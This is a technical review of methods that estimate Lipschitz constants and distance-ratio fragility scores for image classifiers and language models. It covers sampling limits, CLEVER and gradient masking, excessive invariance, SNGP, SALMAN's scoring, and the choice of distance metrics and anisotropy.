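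It does not shrink for the Lipschitz constant itself. On a convex domain, $r$ is at least $q_N$, and $\omega(r)$ is close to $Lr$ for small $r$, so the last term is about $4L$ or more, which would allow even an estimate of zero. The largest sampled ratio still approaches $L$ as the samples fill the domain, because any two points eventually have samples close to them, but the theorem does not give the rate.

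#### The minibatch algorithm

Comparing all pairs of $N$ samples takes about $N^2/2$ distance calculations, or 2.4 billion for the 70,000 images of the MNIST digit collection. To reduce this number, Dölz and colleagues shuffle the samples, divide them into batches of size $C$, compare only pairs in the same batch, and keep the largest output change found at each input distance. The number of calculations is then proportional to $NC$.

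On MNIST, batches of ten gave an estimated Lipschitz constant of 0.179, about three-quarters of the 0.242 found using all pairs, while comparing only about one pair in 7,800. A search for fragile inputs depends on close pairs, and batching affects these most because a given image and its nearest neighbour have only about a one in 7,800 chance of landing in the same batch.

On about 1.5 million ImageNet photographs, the estimate for the classifier AlexNet rose from 0.0077 with batches of 10 to 0.0106 with batches of 100, and stayed there with batches of 1,000. Computing time rose from 2 hours with batches of 10 to more than 7 hours with batches of 1,000. The plateau does not prove that the estimate is near the true value, since the estimate for the function with the bump also stays at zero until a sample lands on the bump.

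#### Checks against known and computed constants

Dölz and colleagues checked the estimate on a network with a single linear layer that predicts Californian house prices. The exact constant, which is the norm of the weight matrix, was 1.12, and the sample gave 1.11. Over 100 random initialisations, the error never exceeded about 0.011. A linear network is an easy test because it is equally steep everywhere, so there are no small steep regions for the sample to miss.

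For deeper networks they compared the sampled estimate with the product of the layers' norms and with ECLipsE, a method that calculates a bound from the weights:

| Network | Product of norms | ECLipsE | Largest sampled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 50 units | 134 | 4.10 | 5.22 |
| 3 layers of 200 units | 1,010 | 4.45 | 5.60 |
| 5 layers of 50 units | 1,530 | 2.05 | 1.81 |
| 5 layers of 200 units | 38,800 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
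| 20 layers of 50 units | $10^{12}$ | 0.057 | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The true constant lies between the sampled ratio and the product of norms, which are 5.22 and 134 for the smallest network. ECLipsE's estimate is close to the sampled ratio for the shallow networks, but it is below that ratio for four of the nine networks in the study, including three in the table. A valid upper bound cannot be lower than a ratio that the model produces. Dölz and colleagues conclude that ECLipsE underestimated the constant in those cases. A single pair of inputs can refute a claimed upper bound, but sampling cannot confirm one.

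### The number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension

Ten times as many samples would have found the bump in one dimension, but adding samples doesn't work for images. With $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, the largest distance from any point to its nearest sample shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many samples. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, $2^d$ is about $10^{236}$.

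In high dimensions, sampled ratios can fall far below the steepest slope even when the function is linear. For a linear function with one output and slope $L$, the ratio for a pair of inputs is $L$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between the line joining them and the steepest direction. In 784 dimensions, that cosine is typically about 1/28 for a random pair, so a typical ratio is about 4% of $L$. The chance that a random pair gives a ratio of at least half of $L$ is below 1 in $10^{42}$.

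Malherbe and Vayatis prove a general version. If two inputs are random points in a cube with sides of length 1, and the function has one output and Lipschitz constant at most $k$, then the chance that their ratio exceeds $sk$ is at most

$$5e^{-c\,d\,s^2},$$

where $c$ is a fixed positive number. They conclude that the number of samples needed to estimate the constant grows exponentially with the dimension. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses a worst case in which the function reaches its greatest slope at a single point. A good estimate then needs two samples close to that point, in narrow cones on opposite sides of it.

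Choosing the samples cleverly does not remove the problem. Huang considers functions on a cube of side $M$ whose second derivatives are at most $K$, which limits how sharply the slope can change. Any method that guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$ for all such functions needs at least

$$n \ge \left(\frac{MK}{20\,\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

exact evaluations, with distances measured in the Euclidean way. For $M = 1$, $K = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is $10^d$: 100 evaluations in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, show that LCLS matches this rate of growth, so no method that relies only on a function's values can have a better one.

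These results concern whole cubes, and most points in a cube of images look like static. Photographs and digits vary in far fewer ways, so a large collection covers the natural inputs much better than the formulas would lead one to expect. Ratios computed from such a collection describe the model's response to natural variation, but they may not show how it responds when an attacker changes an image in directions in which natural images never differ.

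### CLEVER and the dispute over masked gradients

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed the CLEVER score to overcome the weakness of a sampled maximum by extrapolating from it. They start with an image, the class a network assigns to it, and a rival class. They draw random points within a distance of 5 from the image and calculate the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores at each point. The length of the gradient is the local slope. They record the steepest slope in each of 500 batches of 1,024 points.

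According to a theorem in extreme value theory, the distribution of such maxima, suitably rescaled, can converge only to one of three families as the batches grow. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. Weng and colleagues fit it to the 500 maxima and use the upper end as their estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. This estimate may be larger than any slope in the sample. The CLEVER score estimates the safe distance by dividing the predicted class's lead over its rival by the estimated constant, with an upper limit of 5.

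They compared the score with the perturbations found by a strong attack due to Carlini and Wagner. They also tested an older method that fits the same kind of distribution to ratios between pairs of random points instead of gradients. The averages below are for randomly chosen rival classes:

| Network | Perturbation found by the attack | CLEVER | Estimate from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.83 | 1.43 | 8.10 |
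| Digits, convolutional | 2.01 | 1.23 | 9.62 |
| Small photographs, fully connected | 0.67 | 0.60 | 4.81 |
| Small photographs, convolutional | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2.50 |

If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of 0.37, the true safe distance is at most 0.37. The estimates from pairs were four to seven times too large. This is expected in high dimensions, where random pairs rarely line up with the steepest direction. A gradient measures the slope in that direction automatically. This experiment is the most direct evidence against inferring worst-case robustness from pairwise ratios, although its pairs were random points around an image rather than natural images.

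CLEVER did better, but it was not a true lower bound either. Its score exceeded the size of a successful attack on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 for 23% of the images with random rival classes. The figure was 2% for two other classifiers.

Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a case in which CLEVER fails completely. The network first rounds each input number to one of 255 levels per unit. This hardly affects its answers, but the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps. A random point almost never lands on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the network an extremely high robustness score. Replacing the jumps with very narrow ramps makes the function Lipschitz continuous, as the theory requires, and leaves the result almost unchanged.

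The staircase is an example of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples although the examples still exist. Pairwise ratios have an advantage over gradients here. The staircase would barely affect ratios between natural inputs, because these inputs are usually many steps apart and the rounding barely changes their outputs.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they intended the score for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can treat the rounding step as if it left the input unchanged when calculating gradients. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with 100 images. With the runner-up class as the rival, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 when the network first reduced the images to 3 bits per colour, and 0.115 when it first compressed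 them as JPEG files. The masking steps therefore did not inflate the score.

The reply solves the problem for masking that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already allowed for that possibility and was more concerned about failures that give no warning, such as numerical errors that reduce gradients to zero. Someone who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treated gradient masking as a matter of degree and tried to measure it directly, so that evaluators would not need a special attack for every suspect network. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) continued the work on sampling by drawing points non-uniformly to estimate local moduli of continuity.

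### Natural neighbours are far apart and perturbations are tiny

Most people would call a photograph the same picture after its brightness is raised by 5% of the full range. For a small colour photograph of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, this adds 0.05 to every number and moves the image by $0.05 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.8. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the classification given by a convolutional network, which Weng and colleagues had trained on such photographs, by moving images an average distance of 0.195. Two different photographs usually differ by much more than a slight change in brightness, so even close neighbours in a collection tend to be many times further apart than an image and its adversarial version.

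The ratio between two neighbouring natural inputs measures the model over a long distance. For a differentiable model on a convex domain, this ratio cannot exceed the steepest slope on the line between the two inputs. So a large ratio is sound evidence that the model is steep somewhere on that line, but the steep stretch may be halfway along, where no natural input lies, and the model may be flat around both ends.

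A small ratio is weaker evidence. If two photographs are 2.8 apart and their outputs differ by 2.8, their ratio is 1. A perturbation of 0.195 in some other direction could still change either photograph's output by 2, a ratio of about 10. Cheng and colleagues treat the ratio as a gradient in the limit of zero distance, but natural neighbours are far from that limit. Using their ratios to find fragile inputs assumes that a model which is steep over long distances around an input is also steep over short ones. The ratios are a safer guide to fragility under natural changes, such as different lighting, which can move an input about as far as its neighbours.

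The analyst could measure ratios at the right distance by adding slightly altered copies of each input to the sample. Random alterations take little compute, but in 3,072 dimensions a random perturbation of length 0.195 typically moves the image only about 0.0035 along any given direction. Finding the steepest direction takes gradients or an attack, both of which the method was meant to avoid.

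## Expansion, collapse and what the task requires

A classifier must stretch some distances and shrink others to work. This undermines the method's second premise, that a large change in distance is a flaw, so even a perfectly measured ratio would not show that a model is at fault.

### Why a classifier has to change distances

Suppose two photographs of cats are 10 apart in pixel distance, and a photograph of a dog is 8 from the first cat. An ideal classifier returns a vector with 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The two cats get the same output, so the ratio of their output distance to their input distance is 0. The first cat and the dog get outputs $\sqrt{2}$ apart, a ratio of about 0.18. A model that preserved every distance would leave the first cat closer to the dog than to the other cat.

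With text, the correct ratio can be very large. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" differ by one word. If their input representations are 0.1 apart and the task is to sort claims into safe and unsafe, the correct ratio is about 14. Such pairs are easy to produce. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) mention a project in which people changed a document's meaning with as few edits as they could.

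Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which moved the image a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise that moved the image the same distance was imperceptible. A classifier should respond strongly to the pineapple and not at all to the noise, so no single threshold on the ratio suits both.

Labels would help an analyst here, because an expansion between two samples with the same label is more suspicious than one between samples with different labels. SALMAN's fragility score does not use labels, so a text whose close neighbours rightly have different answers can get a high score even when the model handles all of them correctly.

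Even when two neighbours have different labels, their ratio does not show how robust either one is. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) considers two training points of different classes and a classifier that switches abruptly halfway between them. The classifier gives each point the same label under any perturbation shorter than half the distance between the two. If it switched right beside one of the points instead, that point would be very fragile, but the pair's ratio would be the same.

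### Separated classes leave room for stable classifiers

If images of different classes were closer together than the size of an attacker's perturbations, an accurate classifier would have to be fragile. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in four standard image datasets. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

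| Collection | Usual perturbation | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The distance between classes is at least three times the usual perturbation size. Yang and colleagues calculated this after excluding a few bad examples. In SVHN, they excluded three of 73,257 images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture.

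They then proved that whenever classes are separated, there is a classifier that is both accurate and stable. Let $2r$ be the smallest distance between classes. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class, divides it by $r$, and picks the class with the lowest result. An image of a cat scores 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for everything else. Moving the image by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so "cat" stays lowest. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times the size of the usual perturbation. Each score therefore changes by at most $1/r$, or about 9.4, per unit of distance the image moves.

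The labels in these collections therefore never require an answer to change within the usual perturbation, so any such change is the model's error. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in such tasks. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier proved a conflict, but for an artificial distribution whose classes overlap.

The theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it. The construction uses the distance to every possible member of a class, and a training set contains only some of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that finite datasets cannot show that the underlying classes are fully separate. The networks they trained fell far short of the ideal. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 93.8% of unaltered test images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The most robust network in their main comparison classified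 84.5% of unaltered images and 48.6% of attacked ones correctly. Its accuracy was about 43 points higher on attacked training images than on attacked test images, so they attribute the shortfall to a failure to generalise.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, later proved that this failure can be unavoidable without enormous amounts of data. In their construction, each input is a list of numbers. All but the last are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label of +1 or −1 to each combination. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny $\delta$. A classifier that uses only the sign of the last number is always right on natural inputs, but an attacker can defeat it with a perturbation barely longer than $\delta$. A classifier that applies the rule to the other numbers withstands any perturbation shorter than 1. Learning that rule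 requires seeing a large share of the combinations, because the label of one combination can't be inferred from the labels of others. For 1,000 training examples, the construction uses 65,536 combinations, and a learner's average accuracy under attack is below 51%.

This example is also a problem for the distance comparison, because an analyst who compares only natural samples cannot tell the fragile classifier from the robust one. The two classifiers give identical answers on every natural input, so if the output is the label, all their distance ratios are identical too. None of these ratios exceeds 1, because two inputs with different labels differ in at least one of the large numbers and so are always at least 2 apart.

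Real datasets are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found the same tendency in them. More training data reliably improved robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found that a classifier can reach high ordinary accuracy using directions in which the images vary very little. A robust classifier cannot use those directions, because a small perturbation can overwrite that variation.

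### Excessive invariance

A model can also be too stable. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish two faults. A model may change its answer when the correct answer stays the same, or keep its answer when the correct answer changes. They call the second fault excessive invariance. It collapses the distance between inputs that the task requires the model to keep apart.

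They demonstrated it with an invertible network, one that can turn any output vector back into an image. The network's final vector has one number for each class and many others that it ignores when classifying. The researchers combined the class numbers from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class probabilities of the first. This worked for MNIST digits and for ImageNet photographs, where all 1,000 probabilities matched. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to that of a standard ResNet-18. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't be run backwards.

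Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the fault partly to cross-entropy, the usual training objective. It rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using all the evidence. The network can therefore rely on a few highly predictive features and make mistakes when someone changes the others.

Training a model to resist perturbations can make this worse. Tramèr and colleagues tried to make MNIST digits look like different digits while limiting the change to each pixel. They counted an edit as successful if at least 70% of the people who labeled the image agreed on a new label. Automatic edits succeeded for 21% of the digits with a limit of 0.3 and for 37% with a limit of 0.4. Edits that one of the researchers made by hand succeeded for 88% with the 0.4 limit.

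The limit of 0.3 is less than half the distance of 0.737 that Yang and colleagues measured between MNIST classes, so their ideal classifier would keep its original answer on these digits. People would often judge that answer wrong. Classes in a dataset are separated partly because the dataset lacks examples that fall between them. People can recognise many digits in that gap.

One of the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested was mathematically proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any perturbation up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof was sound, but it assumed that the correct label would not change. Among the automatic edits that changed people's answers at this limit, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 51%, while five networks built to resist perturbations agreed on 8% to 27%. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance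 caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had reported the same pattern.

Low ratios in a collection are poor evidence of this fault, because in an accurate classifier most of the smallest ratios come from pairs of the same class, which the task requires the model to collapse. The harmful collapses in these experiments involved images that the researchers had to construct. An analyst could separate harmful collapse from required collapse with a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. However, Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, since anyone who had it could classify a new input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

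### Feature collapse and SNGP

Collapse causes a different problem for models that have to recognise when an input is unfamiliar. A weather chatbot, for example, should ideally decline questions about other topics. An ordinary classifier is badly suited to this because its confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, and an input unlike anything in the training data can lie very far from it.

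A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with the distance from its training data. Pixel distances between images are not very informative, so researchers usually apply it to the features that a neural network computes. This fails if the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, a problem that van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) call feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. In their example with two clusters of points in a plane, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty region landed on one of the clusters. They trace the problem to an objective that trains the network and the Gaussian process together. One of its terms shrinks as the features of the training data move closer together, so training encourages the network to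 collapse them.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, proposed a remedy called SNGP. It replaces the classifier's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. It also rescales the weights in each residual layer to make the earlier layers bi-Lipschitz, which limits both expansion and collapse. The limit on expansion is meant to keep meaningless perturbations from changing the features too much, and the limit on collapse is meant to preserve meaningful differences between inputs. Liu and colleagues report that SNGP, with a single network, was competitive with ensembles of several networks at recognising unfamiliar inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer treatment of SNGP, recommends using both the distance to the training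 data and the distance to the decision boundary.

The evidence that the two-sided limit causes such gains is mixed. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and measured how often each model was more uncertain about a random image of a house number than about a random familiar photograph, where 0.5 is chance. One type of model scored 0.498 without the limit and 0.959 with it, and another scored 0.876 without it and 0.958 with it. But the models with the limit also used a different architecture from those without it, so the comparison does not isolate the limit's effect.

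Van Amersfoort and colleagues also found that SNGP's approximation to the Gaussian process becomes too confident as data accumulate. In a one-dimensional test, it was suitably uncertain in a region without data after 1,000 training points, but almost as certain there as elsewhere after a million. SNGP also doesn't apply its upper limit on stretching distances to batch normalisation, a common rescaling step between layers. The researchers found that these steps could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained networks, so the intended limit did not hold for the network as a whole.

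Another problem is that the limits apply equally in every direction. Liu and colleagues expect bi-Lipschitz features to reflect meaning more than raw pixel distance, but the limits alone do not ensure this. Suppose the features must preserve Euclidean distances to within factors of 0.5 and 1.5. The pineapple and the imperceptible noise each change the input by a distance of 19, so each must change the features by between 9.5 and 28.5. The pineapple can therefore affect the features at most three times as much as the noise does.

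### The form and scale of SALMAN's penalty

SALMAN applies a two-sided standard to individual samples. Cheng and colleagues define the fragility score of a sample $p$ as

$$\frac{1}{|N(p)|}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \left(\gamma(p,q)^3 + \gamma(p,q)^{-3}\right),$$

where $N(p)$ is the set of its neighbours. The first term grows with expansion and the second with collapse. Their sum is smallest when the ratio is 1, where it equals 2, so the ideal model under this score is one that preserves distances.

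This is a strange ideal for a classifier. Suppose two paraphrases are neighbours and the model shrinks the distance between them to a tenth. Their ratio of 0.1 adds about 1,000 to the sum, as much as a tenfold expansion would. The score rises as the model brings the two outputs closer together, even though the model is right to ignore the difference in wording.

Cubing the ratios also gives the most extreme neighbour a lot of influence. A sample with one ratio of 3 and nine of 1 scores about 4.5, while a sample with ten ratios of 1.5 scores about 3.7. A plain average would reverse this order. Cubing helps find samples that are fragile in a single direction, but it also magnifies false alarms from near-duplicates.

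The cube comes from the algebra of the graphs that SALMAN uses to measure distance, not from evidence about how fragility grows. Cheng and colleagues derive it for pairs that line up with a single direction of stretching between the two graphs. They then drop the constants, including the input distance between the two samples, which differs from pair to pair. The derivation therefore does not establish that the score ranks pairs correctly.

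A bigger problem is that the score depends on the units of the output. If one pair has a ratio of 2 and another a ratio of 0.5, both contribute 8.125 to the sum. Multiplying all output distances by the same number breaks the tie:

| Output distances | First pair: ratio | First pair: contribution | Second pair: ratio | Second pair: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | about 64 |
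| Original | 2 | 8.125 | 0.5 | 8.125 |
| Doubled | 4 | about 64 | 1 | 2 |

This can happen without any change in the model's decisions. The expansion term determines almost the whole ranking when the output scale is large, and the collapse term does when it is small. A score based on expansion alone would not have this problem, because rescaling the outputs would multiply every sample's score by the same factor.

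Cheng and colleagues describe no step that puts the first-layer and last-layer vectors on a common scale. Their method gives each edge of a graph a weight of one divided by the squared distance between the two vectors it connects, then measures distance as electrical resistance through the graph. If every output vector doubles in length, the weights fall to a quarter and, as long as the same edges remain, the resistances quadruple. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 become 8 and 2, and the contributions become about 512 and 8.

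One fix would be to divide each ratio by the geometric mean of all the ratios, which is equivalent to centring their logarithms. The two pairs would then have ratios of 2 and 0.5 whatever the units. But the score would measure how far each ratio is from the model's typical ratio, which may not be the ratio the task requires.

#### The test of the collapse term

Cheng and colleagues tested whether collapse adds useful information. They ranked samples first by their largest ratio alone, then by the largest ratio plus the inverse of the smallest, without cubing either. They then perturbed the supposedly robust and fragile samples with spaCy, a language-processing toolkit, and measured the cosine similarity between each text's output vectors before and after. A similarity of 1 means the vector's direction did not change. A useful ranking should produce a large gap in similarity between the two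 groups. The tasks were SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another.

| Model and task | Gap using expansion only | Gap using expansion and collapse |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, RTE | 0.0088 | 0.0316 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.0600 | 0.0611 |
| GPT-2, RTE | 0.0089 | 0.0255 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 0.0259 | 0.0354 |
| LLaMA-7B-v2, RTE | 0.0026 | 0.0144 |
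| LLaMA-7B-v2, SST-2 | 0.0287 | 0.0288 |

The gap grew in all six cases, but never by more than 0.023, and two of the three SST-2 results hardly moved. The relative gains on RTE are larger, but RTE has only about 2,500 texts, so each group contained about 25 if it was 1% of the data, as in the paper's main experiments. Cheng and colleagues give no margins of error. Results for the fragile samples were less consistent on a second measure, the shift in the model's output distribution. With collapse added, the selected samples had a larger shift in four cases, the same shift for GPT-2 on RTE, and a slightly smaller shift for LLaMA on SST-2.

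The experiment also measures only one of the two faults, oversensitivity. It records how far outputs move after an edit, so it can show that the collapse term helps to find oversensitive samples. A model that is too invariant would do well on it, because its outputs would barely move. A test for harmful collapse would use edits that reverse the correct answer, such as adding a "not", and count how often the model's answer failed to change.

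## Choosing the representations and the distances

The method's third premise is that the distances measure something relevant to the task, but the usual distances for images, texts and hidden vectors often do not.

### Pixels and perceived similarity

A picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, looks the same after it moves one pixel to the side, but every black pixel has become white and every white pixel black. For a 28 by 28 pixel picture with brightness between 0 and 1, the Euclidean distance between the two versions is 28, the largest possible for that size. An analyst who compares raw pixels, as in SPADE, would treat the two pictures as opposites.

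A distance fitted to human perception should do better, but it may fit one set of distortions well and others poorly. In *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2025) compared four models of early vision that earlier researchers had fitted to people's ratings of distorted images. For one photograph, they computed the two distortions whose relative strength varied most across the models. They then scaled the distortions for each model so that it responded equally to both. For one model, this made one distortion obvious and left the other invisible, though the researchers judged this by eye and not in a formal experiment.

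### Tokens, edits and meaning

Text has no equivalent of a pixel's brightness value. A tokeniser gives each token an index number, but token 500 isn't necessarily closer in meaning to token 501 than to token 5,000. Sun and colleagues add that no single distance between texts can suit every task. For example, "I am happy" and "I am sad" are equivalent for identifying sentence structure but opposites for classifying sentiment.

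Edit distance is easy to compute but a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. The most common version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing "happy" to "sad" takes four edits and changing it to "glad" takes five, so "happy" is closer to its opposite than to its synonym. Cheng and colleagues use Levenshtein distance in their experiments to make sure they edit supposedly robust and fragile texts equally, but the meanings of those texts may still change by different amounts.

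Choosing a distance was a problem before language models. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork and colleagues proposed that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. They stated this as a Lipschitz condition, which requires that two people's outcome probabilities differ by no more than the distance between the people. The condition needs a measure of how similar two people are for the task, and they acknowledged that finding one was among the hardest parts of their proposal.

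### How SALMAN turns a text into a vector

SALMAN takes its input and output representations from the model's first and last attention layers. Cheng and colleagues compute each vector in four steps:

1. Run the text through the model and collect the outputs of one attention layer. Each attention head produces a vector for each of the $T$ tokens.
2. Average over the heads, which leaves one vector $a_t$ for each token.
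3. Apply a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, to get a weight $\alpha_t$ for each token.
4. Add up the weighted vectors to get a single vector for the text: $v = \sum_t \alpha_t a_t$.

The third step is incomplete. A softmax over tokens needs one number per token, but $a_t$ contains hundreds or thousands. Cheng and colleagues do not explain how they reduce these to one, so anyone repeating the method has to decide how to do it.

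Pooling also makes the effect of a changed word depend on the length of the text. If all tokens have equal weight and one token's vector moves by 1, the pooled vector moves by 0.2 in a text of five tokens and by 0.01 in a text of 100. Adding "not" to a long document may therefore barely change the pooled vector in the first layer, even though it reverses the meaning.

To justify pooling, Cheng and colleagues repeatedly ran models on the same input without fixing the random seed. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, the token vectors from BERT's different runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.23, while the pooled vectors had a similarity of 1.00. This shows that the pooled vectors are repeatable, but not that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A pooling rule that assigned one fixed vector to every text would also score 1.00. Repeatable vectors also don't require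 pooling, because a network with its random elements turned off gives the same hidden vectors whenever it receives the same text.

A more serious limitation is that both representations come from the model under test. Suppose an independent measure of meaning puts a sentence and a misspelled copy at a distance of 0.1, while the model's first and last layers both put them 2 apart. The model has expanded the distance by a factor of 20, but SALMAN computes a ratio of 1 because the expansion happened before its first measurement. SALMAN would also miss a first layer that gave "safe" and "unsafe" nearly the same vector. Measuring distance through a graph does not help, because SALMAN builds the graph from the same vectors.

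An analyst could measure the input distance with a separate sentence encoder instead. The ratio would then cover the whole model, and the same input distances would apply to every model in a comparison. However, any fault in the encoder would look like a fault in the model.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

For a classifier, the output representation can be the class scores, the probabilities or a hidden layer, and each can give a misleading distance. The scores (1, 0) and (11, 10) are 14.1 apart, but both give the first class a probability of 73%, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. When the model is already confident, a large change in the scores can barely change the probabilities. For example, moving from (10, 0) to (20, 0) raises the first class's probability by less than 0.0001. Distances in a hidden layer can reflect information that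 the rest of the model doesn't use.

The analyst also has to choose a formula. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and cosine distance is 1 minus that number. It ignores length, so it can rank pairs in the opposite order from Euclidean distance:

| Pair of output vectors | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (20, 2) | 10.2 | 0.005 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.4 | 1 |

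If the inputs in each pair are 1 apart, the model expands the distance between the first pair tenfold as measured by Euclidean distance, but shrinks it almost to zero as measured by cosine distance.

The right distance depends on how the model uses the vectors. Many language models are pre-norm transformers, in which each block of layers rescales its input before using it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that each block's computation therefore depends far more on the direction of a hidden vector than on its length, and that a coordinate can become very large with little effect on the next block. If hidden vectors grow more for some texts than for others, those texts can move up the fragility ranking even though later layers process them no differently. Scaling every vector to length one prevents this.

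Cosine distance also has two technical defects. It is not a metric, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 apart but each is 0.29 from (1, 1), which makes the route through (1, 1) shorter than the direct one. For small angles, it is also proportional to the square of the angle. If an analyst uses Euclidean distance for inputs and cosine distance for outputs, halving both the input distance and the output angle halves the ratio of output distance to input distance. The closest pairs then look the most stable only because of the formula. Using the angle itself avoids both problems.

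### Shared directions

If a model's vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random ones would have a cosine similarity of about 0. In language models the similarity is often close to 1, a property called anisotropy. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured it in 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. In the layers where representations of different languages overlapped most, the average similarity of random pairs ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

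Cosine similarities can fall in a narrow range because all the vectors share a component. Suppose every vector is the sum of the same vector of length 10 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Two vectors with unrelated individual parts have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and two with opposite parts have 0.98, so the similarity between any two texts is between 0.98 and 1. The shared component doesn't affect Euclidean distance, because it cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. Subtracting the average vector from each vector before comparing them removes the shared component from cosine distance too.

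*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two checks for a shared direction. The first is the average cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs. The second divides the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors:

$$\frac{\left\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_i h(x_i)\right\|}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \|h(x_i)\|},$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the vector for sample $x_i$ and $M$ is the number of samples. A value near 1 indicates a dominant shared direction. In the example above, it is about 0.995 if the individual parts average out to zero.

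SALMAN's tests use cosine similarity to measure how far an edited text has moved, so interpreting them requires knowing the average similarity between unrelated texts. A similarity of 0.98 between a text and its edited copy is high if unrelated texts average 0.2, but not if they average 0.99.

### Dominant dimensions

Anisotropy can also mean that a few directions contain most of the variation, and subtracting the average does not cure this. Holmström and colleagues counted how many principal components, the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, they needed to capture 98% of the variance:

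| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine but very different geometry. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore also uses IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is spread and does not change when all the vectors shift together.

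In Qwen3-8B, two directions account for 98% of the average squared Euclidean distance between random vectors. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise the language of a text. In the layers with this concentration, a classifier that saw only the dominant directions did no better than chance, while one that saw only the remaining directions was 96% to 99% accurate. A distance ratio computed in those layers would barely reflect a change of language. The models most affected were also the best at transferring skills between languages, so a concentration that distorts the measurement does not necessarily harm the model.

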